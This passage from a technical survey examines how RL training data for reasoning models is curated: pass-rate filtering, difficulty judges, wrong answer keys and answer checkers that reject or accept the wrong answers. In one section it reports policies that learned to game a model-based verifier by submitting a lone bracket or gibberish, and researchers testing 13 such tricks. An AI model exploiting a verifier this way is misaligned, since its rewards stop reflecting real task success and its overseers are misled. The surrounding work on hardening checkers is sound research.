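With β = 1 and p = 0.5, the exact distance is 0.120, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The approximation gets worse as the penalty weakens. With β = 0.1, the exact distance is largest at a pass rate of about 10%. The theory supports dropping questions at both extremes of pass rate, but it doesn't establish that 50% is ideal.

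Their experiments are better evidence. At each training step, the policy attempted questions 16 times each, and the program kept those whose pass rate fell within a set range. It continued until it had 16 questions for the update. The table shows the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Pass rates kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
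| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised the average score from 39.6% with plain GRPO to 41.8%. The smaller model gained 3.8 points over plain GRPO. The paper's abstract lists gains of up to 12%, but that figure is for one benchmark and is measured against the model's score before any reinforcement learning.

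Models trained with filters that removed questions from only one end of the difficulty range scored between 23.8% and 25.9%, below plain GRPO. One filter removed only questions that no rollout had solved. Such questions contribute no gradient from correctness, so removing them should have been harmless, but the average fell by 1.4 points. Differences of about a point may therefore be due to chance.

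The filtered runs also overtook plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer updates, in one case fewer than half as many. But the narrowest filter took longer overall because it discarded so many rollouts. With 16 attempts, a pass rate between 0.4 and 0.6 means seven, eight or nine passes, and a question with a true pass rate of exactly 50% misses that range 45% of the time.

### Measuring a pass rate

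A laboratory can measure pass rates before training as follows:

1. Take the checkpoint that training will start from, and use the same prompt, temperature, token limit and verifier as in training.
2. Have it attempt each question n times.
3. Run the verifier on every attempt, count the passes k, and estimate the pass rate as k/n.
4. Drop the questions it always solved, and set aside those it never solved for a separate check.
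5. Store the counts, and measure again as the policy improves.

Copying the training set-up matters when measuring the pass rate, because the pass rate depends on every part of that set-up. A question that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning has a pass rate of zero if the limit is 8,000. An answer checker that rejects a common format makes every question answered in that format look harder.

The number of attempts per problem varies between laboratories. Skywork-OR1 used 16 for mathematics and eight for code. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses four attempts at each programming problem, drops the problems solved all four times, and does not repeat the filter during training. Sixteen attempts at 105,000 problems make 1.68 million responses. If they average 8,000 tokens, the model generates about 13 billion tokens before training begins, and each new starting model has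 to generate its own responses.

Small numbers of attempts give rough estimates. The standard error of a measured pass rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured pass rate is 18 percentage points for eight attempts, 12.5 for 16 and 6 for 64. Errors matter most near pass rates of 0% and 100%, because filters act there. If a question's true pass rate is 10%, the model will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. After zero passes in eight attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true pass rate is 31%, by the same formula as for a clean audit sample.

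A filter based on four attempts can also drop useful easy questions. A question with a true pass rate of 80% passes all four attempts 41% of the time, so the filter would often drop it, even though a group of eight rollouts on it would produce a gradient 83% of the time. Losing such questions is acceptable when questions are plentiful.

Making the attempts in two stages saves some computation. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes Pilot-Commit, in which the policy first makes a few attempts at each question. It makes the rest only on questions whose early pass rate falls within a chosen range, then trains on both sets of attempts. The range extends further towards hard questions than easy ones, for example from 10% to 80%. The reasoning is that hard questions will move into the middle as the policy improves, while nearly solved ones have already passed through it. Bae and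 colleagues found that filtering out only the easiest or only the hardest questions did worse than a symmetrical filter, but they did not test a range that was slightly off centre.

The number of correct answers, k, in n attempts can also determine how many rollouts a question gets. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) gives more rollouts to questions with a higher variance, which it estimates as k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). This estimate is correct on average. Substituting k/n for the true success rate p in p(1 − p) underestimates the variance, by a quarter on average when there are four attempts.

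### Asking a judge to rate the question

A judge can rate a question's difficulty in one call, without anyone attempting the question. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025) tested this on 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, which labels each one Easy, Medium or Hard. GPT-4o read each problem and chose the same label as the site 37.75% of the time, only slightly more than the 33% expected from random guessing. LightGBM, a much simpler model that combines many decision trees, reached 86%.

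GPT-4o mostly erred by underrating problems. Of the 385 that LeetCode called Hard, it labelled 321 Easy, 43 Medium and only 21 Hard.

The comparison was unequal because LightGBM had more information than GPT-4o. Tabib and Deedar had removed or reworded the numerical limits, such as the maximum input size, in the text that GPT-4o read. LightGBM had those limits and also each problem's acceptance rate, the share of people's submissions that succeed. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the value of outcome data than about how well either model understands a problem.

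Tabib and Deedar then had GPT-4o write 385 new Hard problems, modelled on 21 real ones, and label them in a separate step. It labelled 384 of them Medium and one Hard. They treat this as an inconsistency in how the model judges difficulty. But nobody measured how hard the new problems were, so GPT-4o may have failed to write hard problems and then labelled them correctly. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it labelled each problem once without reasoning first.

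Even a strong judge can be wrong about how hard a question is for another model. If it finds a short solution immediately, it may underestimate the difficulty for a policy that would miss that solution. It usually has no information about the policy's pretraining data, so it may rate a famous olympiad problem as very hard when the policy has memorised the answer. It also can't infer from the question that the policy makes arithmetic slips in long calculations or that the answer checker rejects a certain notation. LeetCode's labels describe difficulty for people, so a judge that reproduced them perfectly could still misjudge difficulty for a model.

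Pass rates measured on another model have some of the same limits. Before training, Bae and colleagues filtered one dataset using pass rates from either their own starting model or a stronger one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Filtering with the starting model's pass rates gave a final average of 26.3%, no better than plain GRPO, while filtering with the stronger model's gave 28.4%, possibly because the stronger model was closer to what the policy would become. On the questions chosen during training, its pass rate was higher than the starting policy's but lower than the finished policy's.

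### Calibrating a judge against pass rates

A judge's ratings can be useful even when its labels are wrong, provided that harder questions tend to get higher scores. A small set of measured pass rates can then show what each score means. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data Difficulty*, a study by Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, used this approach to select programming problems. They call it predict-calibrate-select:

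1. **Predict.** GPT-4o scores each problem from 1 to 5 on five aspects of difficulty. Algorithmic thinking counts for 45% of the total, implementation for 35%, a third aspect for 10%, and understanding the problem and breadth of knowledge for 5% each. The final score is the average of three separate assessments.
2. **Calibrate.** Qwen3-4B attempts a subset of the problems four times each. The researchers choose the score boundaries that best reproduce the measured shares of easy, medium and hard problems.
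3. **Select.** The pipeline removes problems that score below the easy boundary.

The boundary between easy and medium was 2.5, and the boundary between medium and hard was 2.75. A problem that scored 3.03 was among the hardest 30% in this dataset, though without calibration someone might have read a 3 on the five-point scale as average. GPT-4o's scores were bunched in the lower half of the scale, which fits its tendency to underrate LeetCode problems.

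Li and colleagues point out that the predicted and measured shares of easy, medium and hard problems were almost identical. This is weak evidence, because two adjustable boundaries can reproduce almost any three shares, even if the scores are random. Better evidence is that dropping the lowest-scoring 30% of problems removed more than 65% of the easy ones, whereas random removal would have taken only 30% of them.

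Li and colleagues tested the filter by training Qwen3-8B on two existing datasets, each with and without filtering. Filtering raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, from 31.4% to 33.1% with one dataset and from 29.7% to 31.4% with the other. With the first dataset, accuracy on hard problems rose from 5.0% to 8.7%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 84.9% to 81.4%. The paper's main result is a gain three times as large as with a widely used dataset. That gain comes from a new collection of 13,300 problems, and Li and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the problems being more recent.

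Suppose a laboratory wants to calibrate a judge that has scored 50,000 questions for difficulty from 1 to 5. It takes 100 questions at random from each score and has the policy attempt each one eight times.

| Judge score | Questions | Average pass rate | Never solved | Always solved | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 93% | 1% | 70% | 29% |
| 2 | 14,000 | 78% | 4% | 41% | 55% |
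| 3 | 15,000 | 55% | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 4 | 9,000 | 31% | 34% | 6% | 60% |
| 5 | 4,000 | 12% | 68% | 1% | 31% |

The judge ranks the questions well by difficulty, and the calibration took only 4,000 rollouts. About 27,200 questions, or 54% of the whole set, would give mixed results. If the laboratory keeps only the questions scored 3 or 4, that share rises to 66%, but it loses more than 11,000 useful questions that the judge scored 1, 2 or 5.

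Questions with a score of 3 have an ideal average pass rate of 55%, but the average alone is misleading because the policy solves 30% of them either every time or never. A judge is therefore better at choosing which questions to measure than at replacing the measurement. Measuring all 50,000 questions would take 400,000 rollouts, or 14.7 per useful question found. Calibrating the judge and then measuring only the questions scored 3 or 4 would take 196,000, or 12.3 per useful question. This is a modest reduction, and the calibration table goes out of date as the policy improves.

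### Keeping estimates current during training

A model can also learn to estimate difficulty from the rollouts that training already produces. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, trained a small text encoder to predict a question's pass rate from its wording. For the first 100 steps, training ran as usual and the encoder learned from the results. After that, the policy attempted only questions with a predicted pass rate between 20% and 80%, while the encoder kept learning.

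They compared this with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that generates extra rollouts and discards the groups with identical rewards. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO reached an average of 37.9% on five mathematics benchmarks in 528 GPU hours, and DAPO reached 39.8% in 905. GRPO with the encoder reached 39.4% in 530 hours. Replacing only DAPO's discarding step with the encoder gave 40.3% in the same time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points and was smallest on the dataset that already consisted mostly of questions of medium difficulty.

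Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, estimate difficulty by reusing old rollouts. The obvious problem is that an older policy wrote them. Their method corrects for this:

1. For each rollout, store its reward and the probability that the policy gave it at the time.
2. Compute the probability that the current policy would give the same rollout, and divide it by the stored one. The result is the rollout's weight, which has an upper and a lower limit.
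3. Estimate difficulty as the weighted share of failures.
4. If a few rollouts dominate the weights, or the question has no stored rollouts, estimate its difficulty from similar questions in a measured set of 256.

For example, a question might have two stored passes and two stored failures, for a raw failure rate of 50%. If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely to write the passing responses and half as likely to write the failing ones, the weighted failure rate is (0.5 + 0.5)/(1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 25%.

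One of the methods they compared it with keeps a running estimate of each question's pass rate as a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution has two parameters, α for passes and β for failures (unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty), and its mean is α/(α + β). Both start at 1. After k new rollouts with s passes, the update is

α ← λα + (1 − λ) + s
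β ← λβ + (1 − λ) + (k − s)

where λ controls how quickly old results fade and was 0.5 in the experiment. If two of the first eight rollouts pass, α becomes 3 and β becomes 7, for an estimate of 30%. If six of the next eight pass, α becomes 8 and β becomes 6, and the estimate rises to 57%. Without fading it would be 50%. The method then draws a random value from the distribution instead of using its mean, so training occasionally revisits questions whose difficulty is uncertain.

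Zhou and colleagues also tested the policy itself as a judge, prompting it to read each question and output an estimate of its own chance of success. To compare the methods, they used each method to select questions with an estimated pass rate of 50%, then measured how far the actual pass rates were from 50%.

| How difficulty was estimated | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 37.2 points |
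| Judge | 36.9 points |
| Earlier rollouts, uncorrected | 29.9 points |
| Beta distribution | 28.4 points |
| Similarity to measured questions | 27.8 points |
| *DARE*'s weighted rollouts | 18.9 points |
| Fresh rollouts | 16.9 points |

The judge was barely better than random selection. However, it was a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model limited to 32 tokens per reply, so the result is weak evidence of how a frontier model with time to reason would perform. Even estimates from fresh rollouts were off by 17 points, mostly because eight attempts are a small sample.

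More accurate estimates did not clearly produce a better policy. When the judge and *DARE* were each used only to select questions, both led to 69.8% on MATH-500, compared with 67.4% for random selection. On 500 questions, a 2.4-point difference could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selecting by difficulty mainly speeds up training and does little for final accuracy.

The complete *DARE* method also favours questions of medium difficulty, gives hard questions extra rollouts with hints, and rewards short answers to easy ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the estimator alone raised the average score on five benchmarks from 45.2% to 47.0%, and all the changes together raised it to 50.8%. The paper reports larger gains for a 7-billion-parameter model, but lists the same baseline scores for both models, which suggests an error.

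*DARE* also uses a Beta distribution, but only to decide how often to sample each question. At the paper's settings, a question with an estimated pass rate of 30% is about 6,000 times less likely to be drawn than one at 50%, so in practice the rule works much like a narrow filter, although Zhou and colleagues say it keeps some easy and hard questions in training.

### Checking quality as well as difficulty

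A mid-range pass rate doesn't show that a question is sound. Skywork-OR1 found this when it combined pass rates with human and judge checks. It first applied rules that removed problems if they contained links or seemed to depend on a missing figure, and kept a programming problem only if its reference solution passed all its tests. It then measured pass rates and dropped every problem that a model had always or never solved.

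They then had people read a few hundred of the remaining mathematics problems. Some were incomplete, including one that stated only that five spherical surfaces can divide space into parts and contained no question. The model had still given the stored answer for that problem at least once in 16 attempts, perhaps because it had seen the problem in training or the answer was easy to guess.

To find more flawed problems, the developers had two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, assess whether each problem was clear, complete and well formatted. Each judge voted 16 times per problem, and the developers kept problems that received at least nine approvals out of 32 votes. This removed between 1,000 and 2,000 problems. The threshold was lenient, since one judge's approvals could be enough to keep a problem that the other rejected every time. Repeating the vote 16 times reduces random variation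 in a model's verdicts but doesn't correct its consistent mistakes.

A brief quality check before measuring pass rates would have avoided the rollouts on incomplete problems, but the judges would have had to read about twice as many problems.

### Writing questions to a target difficulty

When a dataset has too few questions of medium difficulty, a model can write new ones. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models can aim for a given difficulty. The model writing the questions first asks two solver models four rounds of questions to find out what each can do. It then writes a mathematics question that one of them should solve and the other should not. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves the question three times to supply the reference answer, and the attempt counts only if all three answers agree.

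The 20 solvers formed 190 pairs, and each writer had ten attempts per pair. The calibration rate is the share of attempts in which exactly one solver in the pair was right.

| Writer | Calibration rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

Weaker models mostly failed by writing questions that were too easy, which makes it more plausible that GPT-4o's supposedly hard programming problems were of medium difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large, and worst when both were strong. Newer, stronger models may do better.

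The calibration rate counts final questions that exactly one of the two solvers gets right, with one attempt each. It only approximates the share of questions that separate the solvers, because either one may be the solver that succeeds. If both had a true pass rate of 50%, exactly one would be right half the time by luck. For choosing training questions, having the policy attempt each new question several times and keeping those with mixed results would be more useful.

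Pratt and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to write calibrated questions. The reward was 1 for a calibrated question, 0.2 for one that was too easy and −0.2 for one that was too hard. They suggest that penalising overly hard questions helped because unclear questions tend to count as too hard. A model rewarded only for writing questions that a solver gets wrong could succeed by leaving out a necessary fact.

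### What a pass rate of zero can mean

A policy may never solve a question because the question is too hard for now, its answer key is wrong, or it is impossible to answer as written. The number of correct answers is zero in all three cases. The audit of SWE-Gym found that most of the tasks its model never solved had faulty tests.

A filter that selects very hard questions also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and the policy never produces the wrong answer in the key. If the policy also fails all eight attempts at 15% of the sound questions, 1,925 questions will have no passes, and 26% of those will have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the whole set.

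More attempts resolve some of the uncertainty. If the true pass rate is 5%, another 64 attempts will include at least one pass 96% of the time. At 1%, they will do so only 47% of the time, so even 64 failures don't show that a question is faulty.

A stronger model can often show, in fewer attempts, whether a question is hard or faulty. If it reaches the stored answer without seeing it, the question is probably sound and can be set aside until the policy has improved. If it repeatedly gives the same answer and that answer differs from the stored one, the stored answer is the most likely source of the problem. If its answers vary, the question may be ambiguous or too hard for both models, and a judge can check it for missing information before a person decides.

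Deleting every unsolved question is reasonable for mathematics problems that are easy to replace. It removes most wrong answer keys without anyone having to find them, but also removes some hard questions that the policy could have learned from later. Unsolved agent tasks that are hard to replace are worth auditing before they are deleted.

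## Finding wrong answer keys and faulty answer checkers

When a response does not match the stored answer, the verifier gives it no reward. The response is usually wrong, but the answer key, the question or the checker may be at fault instead, and each of these faults needs a different repair.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong response | The key is 12, the response is 11, and 12 is correct | None |
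| Wrong key | The key is 12, the response is 11, and 11 is correct | Correct the key |
| Incomplete key | The question asks for an integer whose square is 144, the key is 12, and the response is −12 | Add the missing answer |
| Ambiguous question | The question asks how many whole numbers there are between 1 and 10, the key is 8, and the response is 10 | Reword or drop the question |
| Faulty checker | The key is 1/2 and the response is 0.5 | Repair the checker |

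### From a disagreement to its cause

Most disagreements with the answer key are ordinary wrong responses, so auditing all of them would waste effort. It makes sense to start with questions where a model repeatedly gives the same answer, but one that differs from the key.

The steps below run from cheap to expensive:

1. Show a judge the question, the key, the end of the raw response and the answer that the checker extracted from it. Ask whether the extraction is right and whether the two answers mean the same thing. If they do, the checker is at fault and nobody has to solve the problem.
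2. If the answers differ, give the question alone to one or more strong solvers. Ask for every correct answer and any assumption it depends on.
3. Compare the solvers' answers with the key and the response, labelled only A and B so that the judge can't tell which is the key.
4. Where possible, test both answers by calculation, for instance by substituting each into the original equation.
5. If calculation can't settle the matter, show a judge a derivation of each answer, again unlabelled, and ask for the first step at which they diverge.
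6. Have a person confirm any change to the key.

If one derivation contains a mistake, its answer is wrong. If both are sound under the same reading of the question, the key is incomplete. If they are sound only under different readings, the question is ambiguous. An incomplete key also needs a note on whether the question asks for one solution or all of them, because −12 alone is a wrong answer to a question asking for every integer whose square is 144.

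The judge in step 1 should not receive the policy's reasoning, which might lead it to accept a wrong answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a grader that receives only the problem, the key and the selected answer. A correct argument elsewhere in the response does not count in favor of a wrong answer. The grader was right on 99.1% of 114 constructed cases, which included changes of notation and integers that were off by one. Its only mistake was to accept an empty answer, which a fixed rule can reject before the model is called.

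### Why agreement among solvers is not proof

When several solvers agree on an answer that differs from the key, they may be right, but they may also have learned the same mistake from the same web page or made the same unstated assumption. In Kohli's test of nine frontier judges, even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Unanimous disagreement with a key is also weaker evidence of an error when most keys are correct. Suppose 500 of 10,000 keys are wrong. The solvers all give the right answer to 60% of those 500 questions, and all give the same wrong answer to 3% of the other 9,500. Automatically replacing every key they unanimously disagree with would fix 300 errors and introduce 285 new ones.

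Agreement with the key can mislead too. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes checking the answer keys of 1.36 million Indian exam questions. GPT-OSS-120B solved each question once, and a judge compared its answer with the key. This confirmed about 80% of the keys. Four more attempts at each remaining question confirmed another 8%, and sixteen more confirmed a further 4%. The researchers dropped the rest, which left 1.25 million questions.

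One matching attempt at any stage was enough to confirm a key. If a key is wrong and the solver gives the same wrong answer in 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one match in 21 attempts is 66%. The rule also drops sound questions that the solver can't answer. Recording how many attempts gave each answer would make the check more informative without extra compute. For example, a key that matches only one of 21 attempts is suspect if 18 of the others agree on a different answer.

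A filter based on one model's answers can still help training. *DeepVision-103K* (2026), which presents a set of mathematics problems with images, used Gemini 3.0 Flash to filter 99,000 problems. This removed 22,000 that had garbled text, mismatched images or answer keys that disagreed with Gemini's solutions. A model trained on the filtered data averaged 70.10% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.93% for one trained without the filter. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from removing wrong keys, or how many sound but difficult problems the filter discarded.

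### A set of wrong answers that were partly right

In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, a model trained on incorrect answers came within about five points of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, which suggested that wrong keys do little damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked whether the answers labeled incorrect were actually wrong.

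An automatic checker marked some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set, as wrong. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognize an equivalent form of the correct answer.

They then rechecked the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers to each problem.
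2. The symbolic checker math-verify compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list.
3. If it found no match, GPT-5 judged whether the answer was equivalent to any on the list.
4. The researchers inspected 100 random cases, added the judge's mistakes to its prompt, ran it again and drew a new sample. After two rounds of revision, the final 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

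GPT-5 Pro found incomplete keys for 9.0% of the problems. Zhu and Kang removed these and the problems with missed equivalent forms, 16.4% of the set in total, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers. If 16.4% of the answers were actually correct, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. The first spot check may have been unlucky, or the later procedure may have missed some correct answers.

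The procedure is well suited to removing correct answers from a set that should contain only wrong ones. If GPT-5 Pro lists a false answer and an item matches it, the researchers lose one usable item. A laboratory that is repairing answer keys needs a stricter procedure, because the false answer would go into the key. The judge's prompt is also too lenient for repairing keys, because it lets the judge accept any one of several correct answers even when a problem asks for all of them.

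Zhu and Kang next trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using either clean keys or the remaining wrong ones. With the wrong keys, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the competition problems in AIME and AMC. The wrong keys worked no better than a reward for putting any answer in a box. Using random numbers as keys made the model worse than it was before training. When clean and wrong keys were mixed, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with all wrong keys.

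Wrong keys of this sort are easy for the policy to match because they are the model's own mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the clean ones, so training reinforced errors it already tended to make. Human errors may not be as easy to match, so the researchers also tested a dataset containing annotators' errors.

Researchers reviewed 600 training items from BIRD, a Text2SQL dataset, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and, separately, on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a version of BIRD's test set in which other reviewers had corrected 161 of 498 items. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original items than after training on the corrected ones.

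Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong answer keys. With half the mathematics keys wrong, five variants of GRPO scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean keys, although one of the five corrects for noisy rewards and was given the true error rate. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) proposes Online Label Refinement, which corrects the keys during training, but Zhu and Kang did not test this method.

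Their results undermine the claim that entirely wrong keys work nearly as well as correct ones. The earlier finding partly holds, since the model trained on wrong keys still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. The box reward produced a similar result, which suggests that the model trained on wrong keys had mostly learned the answer format. With several attempts per problem, that model did worse than the untrained one.

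The evidence is weaker against Lv and colleagues' result that training still worked with rewards reversed on 40% of problems. Zhu and Kang argue that random reversals are unlike the errors of real verifiers, but they did not repeat the experiment. Reversing a problem's rewards favours every wrong answer, whereas a wrong key favours only one. A policy might tolerate reversed rewards but still learn the wrong answer from a bad key, so a laboratory should not treat 40% as a safe rate of wrong keys.

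### How answer checkers reject correct answers

A checker can reject correct answers (false negatives) even when the answer key is perfect. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each problem four times. Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer.

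Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the key. Both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found one mistake. The true share may be higher, because an answer counted only if both models accepted it, and the researchers did not check the answers the models had turned down. The review also found three wrong keys. The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and notation.

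These errors remove training signal when the policy is weak. Early in one run, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%. For the 15% of questions that made up the difference, at least one rollout was correct, but the whole group received zero reward.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without a judge. The method rewrites a known answer in a way that can't change its meaning, so any rejection must be a false negative. Xin applied 43 kinds of change, including some that did alter the meaning, to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

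| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 0% |
| Exact, numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| math-verify, LaTeX mode | 79.9% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | 0% |

The comparison counts only the types of rewrite that each configuration is supposed to support. The configuration in the second row never rejected an equivalent answer, but on 12.7% of them it crashed, timed out or failed to parse the answer. A training program that gives zero reward whenever a verdict is missing would hide the difference between these failures and rejections. Better parsing would help this configuration, but looser comparison would not.

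The two modes of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. Trivial differences in spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in LaTeX mode. For example, it accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin counted each rewrite equally, but real responses may seldom put a full stop inside the box. The percentages therefore compare checkers but do not estimate how often each would fail in training. Nearly two fifths of the answers were also synthetic, and excluding them narrowed the range to 57.5–88.3%.

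Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of these checkers on mathematics. More than 99% of the responses the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct responses on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. They accepted a smaller share of correct responses from stronger models, because those models solved problems with more complicated answers.

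Model-based checkers handle differences in wording and notation better than rule-based checkers but are more likely to accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same study rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

The pairs below show why neither a looser rule nor a more flexible judge is always an improvement.

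| Key | Response | Same answer? | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2. | Yes | Rejecting it for the full stop |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Yes | Comparing only the text |
| 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 | Yes | Failing to simplify |
| 3.14 | 3,14 | If the comma is a decimal mark | Reading it as a list of two numbers |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | If the question allows rounding | Accepting an estimate as exact |
| 1.27% | 1.3% | If two significant figures are enough | Ignoring the required precision |
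| 10,000 | 10,001 | No | Accepting it as a rounding difference |

Xu and colleagues list 85.71 and 1.3% among their examples of correct answers that rule-based checkers reject. Both are reasonable in many school problems, but the second differs from its key by 2.4%. The last pair passed one of the configurations Xin tested, which allows a relative difference of 0.0001. At 10,000 this tolerance equals 1, so every off-by-one answer passes at that size or above.

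The rule in *Aryabhata 2* is much looser. It accepts a numerical answer within 1% of the key or within 0.01, whichever margin is larger. If the key is 200, any answer from 198 to 202 passes, even in a counting problem, and if the key is 0.005, an answer of zero passes. This tolerance may suit measured quantities in physics, but it accepts near misses, which stalled learning in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Storing the allowed precision with each question would avoid applying one tolerance to all of them.

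### Rechecking only the rejected answers

Calling a model only when the rules reject an answer saves computing time and limits the model to cases where it can help.

Xu and colleagues built TinyV for this purpose by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. TinyV takes the question, the answer key and the extracted answer, and outputs "True" or "False". A version that generated reasoning before its verdict gave similar results, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

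With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.8% with Prime Verifier alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 57.2% to 60.0%. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from HardVerify-Math, which the same researchers built from questions on which Prime Verifier fails. Its score there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while its average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on those three rose by 1.6 points. The training questions also had known false negatives, so TinyV would probably help less on a dataset of plain numerical answers.

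Huang and colleagues found that using a general reasoning model as the fallback raised scores by 2.3 points across six benchmarks. The fallback increased training time by 25.7%, compared with 6% for TinyV, perhaps because the model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict.

A fallback can only turn rejections into acceptances, so each wrong answer it accepts is a new false positive. The model that Huang and colleagues used recovered half of the correct answers among those rejected on DeepScaleR, but 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 rejected answers were correct, it would restore 50 of them and accept about 21 wrong ones. Those 21 would do limited damage if they were scattered at random, but the policy may learn to produce more answers like them.

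The researchers fine-tuned the fallback to make it more accurate. On a fixed test set, the new version recovered more correct answers and accepted a smaller proportion of wrong ones. During training, however, the policy learned to submit a single bracket or a long run of gibberish, which the fallback accepted. The policy's best score was 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% achieved with rules alone.

The researchers then tried 13 such tricks on a range of models. Models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were generally easier to fool than xVerify, which was trained to give the verdict directly. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted at most about 1% of the wrong answers in the main categories of attack, and a model trained with it showed no sign of exploiting it. A model's size did not reliably protect it. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 37.8% of wrong answers that came with an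 explanation, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted none.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. TinyV's prompt describes the task as finding correct answers that a checker has wrongly rejected, which suggests that the answer is correct. Asking only whether two answers are equivalent would avoid this. Fixed rules can also reject blank answers, lone symbols and overlong text before the fallback runs.

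### Fuzzing a checker before training

Fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs to find ones it handles badly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers, comparing each one with a stricter version:

1. Collect tasks with trusted answers.
2. Generate variants of each answer, and record whether each is correct. Include harmless changes of format as well as errors.
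3. Run the ordinary checker and the strict one on every variant.
4. Log the raw text, the extracted answer, both verdicts and any parsing failure.
5. Sort the disagreements by type of change, repair the checker and test it on new variants.

An answer that only the ordinary checker accepts may be a false positive, and one that only the strict checker accepts may be a false negative. Someone still has to read examples of each, because the strict checker can be wrong. Comparing the checkers doesn't reveal errors that both make, but the labels from step 2 catch some of these.

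Structured outputs need the same treatment as mathematical answers. An agent might call a calendar tool by writing a JSON object, a set of named fields and values. A checker that only checks that the required fields are present would accept a meeting on the wrong day. Ray deliberately wrote a weak checker of this kind, gave it 500 wrong calls and added checks to it one at a time.

| Check added | Wrong calls still accepted |
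|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is correct | 374 |
| Values are correct | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| Output contains only the JSON object | 0 |

Checking the values removed the most errors. Duplicate fields are a less obvious problem because many parsers keep one value and discard the other without warning, so the checker may approve a value that the real tool would ignore. Since Ray planted these faults, the counts show which repairs help but not how common such faults are in practice.

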